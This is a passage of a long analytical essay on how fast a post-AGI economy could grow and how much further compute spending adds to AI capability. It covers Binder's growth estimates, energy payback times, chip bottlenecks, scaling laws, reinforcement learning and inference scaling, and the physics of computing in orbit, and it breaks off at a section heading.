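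Binder (2026) accepts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy without fossil fuels would have a doubling time closer to two years than one. For a long boom, this is a better estimate than 9 to 14 months.

### Construction lags and consumption

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. The faster everything else grows, the more this delay costs. For an economy with one kind of capital:

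**λ = a × e^(−λL)**

Here *a* is the growth rate with no delay, and *L* is the delay in years between making equipment and using it. With a one-year delay, an economy that would have grown at 0.5 a year grows at 0.35, which is 30% less. One that would have grown at 1 a year grows at 0.57, which is 43% less. A delay can't stop growth, but it means that each further improvement in productivity adds less to it.

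The main estimate assumes a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years today, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If the average delay for buildings were two years and equipment arrived immediately, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

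People would also want to consume some of the output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the country produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and argues that competition would push most countries to reinvest more. If one country reinvested everything and grew at 0.8 a year, while its rival reinvested half and grew at 0.4, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. This would be a strong incentive for an arms race, but voters might well prefer to consume more, for example by having bigger houses.

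### Other methods of production

Binder's estimates also suggest that the economy could double every four to eight months with existing or historical methods. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or human resources departments. Factories could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in a fast-growing economy a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total stock for most of that time.

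Robots could make some old methods worthwhile again. Assuming free labour, the Von Neumann growth rate of the United States has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with expensive equipment. If labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill that used many workers and little machinery might be a better choice than a modern one. These estimates are less reliable than the main one, because they combine industrial records from different decades with guesses about how cheaply engineers could build equipment.

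### Is full automation a fair assumption?

All of these growth rates depend on AI and robots doing all the work. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that displaced workers can quickly learn the remaining task. Binder also thinks that regulation would only move the boom elsewhere, since some country would want the profits.

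Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems fair, since the Von Neumann rate is a maximum and no real economy has come close to reinvesting everything. But the calculation is still useful against the claim that materials or construction times rule out rapid growth. Someone who expects the economy to grow by a few per cent a year has to argue that machines won't replace most workers, or that people will choose not to let them.

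### The first doubling

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself. The table shows the share of American output that three industries would have to produce for the economy to grow as fast as possible.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |

Part 2 of Binder's series estimates how long it would take to get from one to the other. The model holds people's consumption at its present level and measures the economy's size by its energy supply, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. Machinery and metals production, which start small, could double within months.

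| Assumptions | First doubling of energy supply | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run around the clock, no construction lags | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Factories keep present hours, no construction lags | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Factories run around the clock, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

With a one-year lag and 30% of output saved, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Scrapping existing buildings for parts would shorten that by a few months at most, since most are houses or still in use.

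AI's power use could at first grow faster than the whole economy. AI drew at most about 24 gigawatts in 2025, less than 1% of the world's electricity, so AI companies could increase their power use tenfold mainly by outbidding other users. After that, the slower growth of total supply would limit them.

### Energy payback time

Building a power source takes energy. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as went into building it, and this sets a speed limit:

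**maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time**

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. In 10 days it generates as much energy as it took to make. Even if all that output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling about once a week.

With current technology, the energy payback time of a solar-powered electricity industry is about 1.6 years, including all the energy its suppliers use. The industry therefore can't double in less than about 1.1 years. The rest of the economy can't keep growing faster than its energy supply unless it uses energy more efficiently.

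Binder also estimates that the payback time could fall to 10.4 days. His hypothetical system uses the plastic-film solar panels and iron-air batteries described in "Which materials would run short?" and sends the power 1,000 kilometres. For each watt delivered, making the panel takes about 0.15 megajoules, the cables and other electrical equipment 0.57, and the batteries 0.17. The total is 0.90 megajoules, which one watt supplies in 10.4 days.

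Factories take energy to build as well. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so they have had little time to spread that energy over many products. Binder's estimate for the whole system, with λ as growth per day, is:

**λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1**

The 154 in the equation represents the energy in the factories. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Other versions of the system, with shorter power lines or no batteries, double every 9 to 23 days.

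The hypothetical system recovers the energy used to build it about 55 times as fast as today's solar industry does, mainly because it uses little material. Most of an ordinary solar panel's mass keeps it working outdoors for decades. The perovskite layers in the thin films need to survive for a year and reach an efficiency of about 25%, which nobody has achieved at scale. The batteries are also unproven. One of their catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year.

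Robots would have to install everything almost immediately, and factories would need to be close together. Adding 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain would stretch the doubling time to as much as a month. The estimate uses the energy that producers need today for each kilogram of material, so it doesn't rely on more efficient smelting. But Binder designed the system and estimated the size of its factories with help from the AI model Claude. A payback time of weeks looks physically plausible, but the exact number of days means very little.

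Even if energy were free, today's other industries would take about five and a half months to double under otherwise favourable assumptions. For the economy to double in weeks, those industries would have to improve as much as the power system does.

World energy use would reach the heat limit of 510 terawatts in about five and a half years if it doubled every 14 months, or in two and a half months if it doubled every 16 days.

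### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a similar process: a period of accelerating growth in which robots build the factories that make more and better robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because building a factory takes much longer than copying software.

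They divide it into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** Better instructions might double workers' output, better organisation might triple it, and office workers switching to manual work might double it again. Together this is a one-time gain of about tenfold.
2. **Robots run the factories.** The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster as the technology improves.
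3. **Nanotechnology takes over.** Tiny machines build almost anything, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

The tenfold gain looks much too high, because workers can't produce ten times as many cars without more steel, electricity and machines. Factories also differ less than a threefold gain from better organisation would suggest. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant more productive than 90% of its competitors makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

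The estimate for robot factories is better supported. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce goods worth $2.6 trillion after subtracting the cost of materials. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate they could replace all their equipment in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that abundant AI labour would cut this to a year or less. Their appendix is more cautious, ending with "a few years, rather than months or decades". This roughly agrees with Binder's estimate, but the two aren't fully independent because the research behind them partly overlaps.

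Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The doubling time would fall to two weeks in a little under six years, after about 14 doublings.

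Power plants have much less room to improve this way, because world energy use can double fewer than five times before it reaches 510 terawatts. Robots have more room, because companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025.

For the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar rely on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex things can copy themselves that quickly. These examples don't show that an industrial economy could grow as fast, because it would have to make power lines and computer chips, which animals don't make.

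### Are leading-edge chips the real bottleneck?

The most important dispute about Binder's estimate is over chips. A reader of Part 1 argued that leading-edge chip production could be the main bottleneck to doubling the economy every year, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Another suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, even if chipmakers could easily make more chips of older designs.

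Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of physical capital to hold back the economy's growth, even if they cost much more than expected. He estimates that data centres would be only about 0.5% of the output of a fast-growing economy. If a machine takes a long time to make, companies can start making more of them at once. The first reader answered that chips might still become the bottleneck after several doublings, because nobody knows whether money can speed up such a complicated industry enough. Binder conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables might not show a shortage within a larger industry.

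The number of chips needed to replace human workers depends on how much computing it takes to replace each one. If one eight-chip server replaces 130 workers, replacing the whole American workforce of about 170 million would take roughly 10 million chips. That is less than half of what Digitimes expects companies to ship in 2027. But if replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, it would take about a billion chips, or about 40 years of output at the 2027 rate. Better chips and software would reduce the number needed in either case.

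Recent evidence partly supports each side. TSMC's plan to double its packaging capacity in a year is what Binder would expect when customers are willing to pay. But ASML's planned growth of 30% a year is far slower than the growth of Binder's economy. American tables from 2017 are unlikely to show this problem, because they group EUV machines with other equipment and no American company makes EUV machines.

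The 30% is a business plan, not a physical maximum. ASML has to build its factories with human workers and could lose a lot of money if the AI boom ended. Its chief executive says its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not the limiting factor. With robot labor and guaranteed orders, ASML could probably expand faster, though nobody has shown that it could double its output every year for a decade.

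The readers' objection is stronger for AI than for the economy as a whole. An economy might double its steel and cement production while using few chips, but AI companies need more chips or better ones to get more computing. If the supply of chips grew 30% a year, it would take about 26 years to increase a thousandfold. At Binder's rate of 0.59, it would take about 12 years.

Chipmakers could avoid EUV by using older manufacturing methods. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV in 2020, but the A100 uses about three times as much electricity as the B200 for the same amount of computing.

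## How much does more computing add, and when is it no longer worth its cost?

How much a slow supply of chips matters depends on how much better AI would get with more compute.

### Scaling laws

Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or size. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen. A common form is:

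**error = E + k × C^(−α)**

Here *C* is the training compute, and *k* and α are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. *E* is irreducible error, which no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. The rest is reducible error, which follows a power law, so multiplying compute by ten always cuts it by the same percentage. The table shows this for α = 0.05.

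| Compute | Reducible error left | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none |
| 10 times | 89% | 11% |
| 100 times | 79% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 29% |
| 10,000 times | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 times | 56% | 44% |

The first tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the original error. The last, from 10,000 to 100,000 times the original compute, removes only 7% and takes 10,000 times as much extra compute as the first. Returns diminish for any positive exponent *α*, because one more unit of compute removes *αkC*^(−α−1) of error, which shrinks as compute *C* grows.

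In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, which relates error to compute with an exponent of 0.05. At that exponent, halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Ord says computer scientists would usually call a problem intractable if the computing it required rose so steeply. He thinks the smoothness of scaling laws shows that returns are predictable, but he also thinks the returns are poor.

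The 2020 formula leaves out irreducible error, which makes returns look somewhat worse than they are. If half of a model's error were irreducible, the other half would have to fall twice as fast to produce the same drop in total error. Ten times the compute would then cut the reducible part by about 21% instead of 11%.

It's also hard to tell how useful a model is from its percentage of error. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. At an exponent of 0.05, each increase would cut the error by only 19%, yet Ord agrees that each produced a very noticeable leap.

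Physical limits leave room for just under three more 70-fold increases in training compute, if the largest training run keeps its share of AI's power. The heat limit for nuclear power allows 2,100 times AI's 2025 power use, and the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips allows a further 130-fold gain, for a total of about 270,000 times as much compute.

Better software could add to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest models' training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. But as Ord's Forethought essay points out, efficiency gains usually lower the constant *k* without changing the exponent, so a developer starts further along an equally flat curve.

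### How much of AI's progress came from compute?

Test scores rise faster with compute than the exponent of 0.05 suggests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

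Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scored 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with 100 times and 91% with 1,000 times. Each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last, partly because no score can exceed 100%, but the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 9% over the three increases.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. The best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

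The 5,000-fold figure depends heavily on its starting point. The best early model in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which used far more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth in compute much smaller. The comparison also mainly covers the most capable models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, so better methods let developers match existing abilities with far less compute.

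Some of the progress in methods also depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. These innovations accounted for about 10% of the overall improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Other innovations help more as training runs grow, so a developer whose compute stopped growing would also lose part of the benefit of better software.

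### Reinforcement learning

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, stalled around late 2024. Since then, developers have put more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers, and into inference scaling, which lets a finished model think for longer before answering.

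Extra compute seems to give worse returns when spent on reinforcement learning than when spent on answering questions. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

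Companies still found this worthwhile because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord then estimates what it would take to match the leap from one GPT generation to the next:

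1. Each leap took about 100 times the pre-training compute.
2. Matching it by thinking longer would take about 1,000 times the compute for each answer, according to earlier estimates.
3. Reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as thinking longer, so it would take about 1,000,000 times the compute.

For xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that the gains reinforcement learning can deliver with little computing are nearly exhausted.

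Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few data points. Companies have probably also found better training methods since o1, when reinforcement learning was too cheap to be worth optimising.

Experiments support the point about methods. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 chip-hours comparing them and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

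**score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

*R₀* is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, and *C_mid* is the compute that achieves half the possible gain. *B* controls how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C_mid* gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the next tenfold increase can add at most another 1%.

But the ceiling depends on the method and model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models that predicted text better after pre-training gained more from later reinforcement learning. Pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore can't fully replace each other.

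None of these curves shows what a thousandfold increase in compute would do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports highly reliable predictions in mathematics only up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, with more variation in coding and planning.

### Thinking for longer

How much models gain from thinking longer depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators typically use. The table shows the average gain over results at the largest typical budget, and the last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

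| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
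| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is rough because it covers only 12 problems. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may reflect the test's rules rather than the model's limits.

Extra thinking can even make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. Beyond 12,000 tokens, further thinking lowered their scores. However, forcing a model to continue is a poor test of models trained to work for longer.

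Agents, AI systems that work through many steps with tools, can also stick with a bad plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trained other models. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their original strategy instead of finding a better one.

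Unlike training, thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates what agents cost per hour of human work they replace, using tasks that each agent completes in half of its attempts. It compares this with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

| Agent | Cost per hour on shorter tasks | Cost per hour on the longest tasks |
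|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Ord sees moderate evidence that the cost of completing longer tasks is growing exponentially, even per hour of work. He notes that his sample is small and that the prices he used for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $350 an hour would cost $35–70 an hour after one year. This is consistent with Ord's finding about the frontier, because the best performance can become more expensive every year while last year's best becomes cheap. In that case, companies would use new abilities widely only after a delay.

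### Why small errors matter in long tasks

A small improvement in accuracy can be worth a lot in a long task. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *H* steps with probability *p^H*. Setting this to one half gives the length of task it completes half the time:

**H = ln(½) / ln(p)**

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
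| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests understate the value of further scaling.

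The returns on compute depend on how quickly it reduces errors in actual steps, which can't be worked out from the formula or from the error in predicting text. When errors are rare, *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. If the error rate fell with an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 12%, and raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would take 10²⁰ times the compute. If the error rate fell as fast as wrong answers did in the data of Mertens and colleagues, the same improvement would take about 800 times the compute.

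Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But without reasoning before answering, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size didn't appear to diminish, though the experiment tested at most four sizes from any one model family.

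The models also made more mistakes as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Making models larger didn't solve this, but letting them think before answering did.

In a final test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, Grok 4 completed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. These gaps are far larger than would be expected from short tests.

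These experiments leave out planning, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the adding. Sinha and colleagues say that progress on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also assume in their formula that an AI never corrects itself. If an AI with 99% accuracy on each step caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99.9%. Because the experiments compare models by size, they don't show how much compute a tenfold longer task takes.

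### Task horizons in a compute slowdown

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how this time horizon depends on compute. Their model has two parts:

1. The horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *C* is training compute.
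2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. In the long run, a constant percentage growth in experimental compute gives a constant percentage growth in *A*.

The horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since about 2019. In the model, this can happen only if the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. It also means that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

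Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They estimate an exponent of about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Extending a horizon from one hour to a working month of 167 hours would take about 80,000 times the effective compute, which is a large increase but far less than an exponent of 0.05 would require.

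Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model must succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer still, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

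The forecast assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a takeoff in which AI researchers improve software on a fixed stock of chips. Including human researchers changes the forecast little. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The dates also depend on the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At close to that pace, a one-month horizon would arrive well before 2029. A compute slowdown could still delay it, but the faster trend weakens the model's assumption of steady growth.

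### Can more copies replace a better model?

Companies can also use extra compute to run more copies of the same AI. For separate jobs, such as answering different customers, twice as many copies do twice as much work. When the copies all work on one problem, each added copy contributes less.

Suppose each copy of a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. Two copies give a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, four give 59%, eight give 83% and sixteen give 97%. The last eight copies add only 14 percentage points, compared with 83 for the first eight. Extra copies help only if someone can recognise the right answer and the problem is within the model's ability.

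Even when success has no upper limit, the gains from independent attempts grow only with the logarithm of their number. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Elo ratings, the chess measure of relative strength. If one team makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team has a ten in eleven chance of winning. Those odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 Elo points. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the task.

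Liu and colleagues compared this with four AI agents that worked on 14 open-ended problems and used up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, the agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, because they learned from their own work. Later they improved more slowly, perhaps because they couldn't abandon the approach they had committed to.

On a shape-packing puzzle, 100 million tokens worked best when divided among three sessions. The ratings imply that this would beat a single long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time. Dividing the tokens is useful, but it only restores the logarithmic gains of independent attempts.

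In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, by contrast, the best human contestants gained more Elo points from each doubling of their time than from the one before. In one contest that the researchers recreated, the agents' scores levelled off during runs of up to three days, and the ten best people eventually overtook them. If AI developers could make agents keep learning as these people did, long sessions would bring much better returns.

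Copies that cooperate face another limit, because some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of a project must happen in sequence, dividing the rest among *n* copies speeds it up by:

**speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)**

Ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. No number of copies can make the project more than ten times as fast. Running each copy faster also shortens the steps that must be done in sequence, so it helps more here than adding copies. But a faster AI still has to wait for a factory to deliver a part or for an experiment to finish.

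Better models can therefore be worth more than extra copies on hard problems. The earlier estimates that Ord uses imply that using 1,000 times as much compute per answer can replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. A company that needs only a few answers might prefer to pay for more compute per answer, while one that serves millions of people would rather pay once for better training.

### When to stop buying compute

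Diminishing returns don't show that a company should stop, because a small gain can still be worth more than it costs. Suppose the value of an AI system grows with the logarithm of its compute, as many test scores roughly do. If each unit of compute costs *c*, the company's profit is:

**profit = a × ln(C) − c × C**

The constant *a* sets how valuable improvements are. One more unit of compute adds *a*/*C* of value and costs *c*. The company should keep buying while the added value is larger, so it stops when the two are equal:

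**C = a / c**

Take an invented company for which *a* is $100 billion.

| Cost of a unit | Units bought | Total spending | Value | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | $100 billion | $461 billion | $361 billion |
| $2 billion | 50 | $100 billion | $391 billion | $291 billion |
| $10 billion | 10 | $100 billion | $230 billion | $130 billion |

The company spends $100 billion whatever the price, so doubling the unit cost halves the compute it buys, but value falls by only *a* × ln 2, or $69 billion. If poorer ores made buildings and machines cost 9% more, the company would buy about 8% less compute and lose less than $9 billion of value.

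In this model, better software doesn't change how much compute the company buys. If software became ten times as efficient, the value would be *a* × ln(10*C*), which equals *a* × ln 10 plus the old value. The company would gain $230 billion, but the next unit of hardware would be worth the same as before.

According to Ord's Forethought essay, leading AI developers have roughly quadrupled their infrastructure every year. Chips' performance per dollar has grown about 41% a year, so spending must have grown almost threefold a year. Either improvements in AI have become much more valuable to these companies, or they expect the value to grow faster than the logarithm of the amount of computing.

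### AI workers and rival companies

Value could rise in proportion to compute if each additional unit ran another AI worker. If each unit produces work worth *w* and costs *c*, it makes a profit of *w* − *c*, however many units a company already has. The company should therefore buy every unit it can get when *w* is above *c*, and none when *w* is below *c*.

Ord's figures suggest that compute could become more than four times as expensive before GPT-5 cost as much as a person on 45-minute tasks. GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of work on these tasks, or $26 per successful hour if it fails half the time and failures do no other harm, while a person costs $120. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 costs $120 per hour even before counting failures, so it would already be more expensive than a person once they are counted.

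A flood of AI workers would probably lower the value of each one, since companies would assign them to the best jobs first. Suppose the value of the next unit is *w* × *C*^(−θ), where θ measures how quickly it falls. The best amount of compute is then:

**C = (w / c)^(1/θ)**

| θ | How total value grows | Compute bought after the unit cost doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the logarithm of compute | One half |
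| ½ | With the square root of compute | One quarter |
| 0.1 | Almost in proportion to compute | About one thousandth |

Higher costs therefore affect how many AI workers companies run much more than how far they improve a single model. Cheaper compute could likewise lead to an enormous increase in the number of AI workers.

Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that financial returns might rise faster than compute. A system that could replace more than half of human labour would be worth far more than one slightly too unreliable to replace anyone. Each generation of AI might then earn enough to pay for the next, until companies ran short of power, chips or training data.

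Competition can also push spending past the point where the technology alone would justify it. Suppose two identical companies compete for a prize worth *V*, such as control of a market, and each expects a share equal to its share of their combined compute. If they also gain *a* × ln(*C*) as before, each one's best choice is:

**C = (a + V/4) / c**

If the prize is worth 4*a*, each company buys twice as much compute as it would alone. Neither gains a larger share, because its rival does the same. An agreement to cut compute back to *a*/*c* would save each company *a* in spending and reduce the value it gets by only 0.69*a*, so both would be better off. But without a way to enforce the agreement, each would do better by breaking it.

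## Would computing in space lift the limit?

The power ceilings worked out so far apply only to Earth. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. Computers in space could use some of the rest and release their heat there. This is the standard reply to the claim that one planet's resources must stop the growth of AI.

Forethought estimates that capturing all the Sun's energy would add about nine orders of magnitude, or 30 doublings, to the five available on Earth. Solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts of electricity. Collectors surrounding the Sun that converted a fifth of its light would supply 7.7 × 10²⁵ watts, 13 billion times as much (10.1 orders of magnitude). Forethought's estimate is a little low for collectors that catch all the Sun's light and about right for collectors that catch a tenth of it.

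Heat released in space can still reach Earth. From 600 kilometres up, Earth fills about 30% of the sky and would catch roughly a quarter of the heat a satellite gives off. Most of that heat comes from the solar panels, which turn only about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. In an orbit where the sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth, each watt of computing would send about one watt of heat to the planet, as much as a data centre on the ground. This is negligible for a few hundred gigawatts of computing, but hundreds of terawatts would need a higher orbit. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, Earth fills only 0.6% of the sky.

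### Collecting sunlight and shedding heat

Google has the most detailed plan for computing in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. Solar panels there face the Sun almost all the time and collect up to eight times as much energy a year as panels at middle latitudes on Earth.

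Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. If cells with 22% efficiency cover 90% of a panel, each square metre supplies about 270 watts. One megawatt therefore takes 3,700 square metres of panel, about half a football pitch.

The computers turn that megawatt into heat. With no air or water to carry it away, the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light, at a rate given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

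**power radiated = ε × σ × area × T⁴**

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, and 0.9 is a reasonable value.

1. At 330 kelvin (57 °C), a perfect radiator gives off 672 watts per square metre.
2. With an emissivity of 0.9, that falls to 605 watts.
3. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square metre of panel gives off 1,210 watts.
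4. One megawatt therefore needs about 830 square metres of panel.

Infrared light from Earth would warm the panels and raise this by about a tenth. Temperature matters much more.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 1 megawatt |
|---|---|
| 300 kelvin (27 °C) | 1,210 m² |
| 330 kelvin (57 °C) | 830 m² |
| 350 kelvin (77 °C) | 650 m² |
| 400 kelvin (127 °C) | 380 m² |

Radiators are large, but smaller than the solar panels that power the computers. SpaceX's first design, AI1, has 110 square metres of radiators for a peak of 150 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). If the radiators emit heat from both sides, they would have to run at about 67 °C, which is hot but plausible for liquid-cooled chips.

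### Radiation, laser links and repairs

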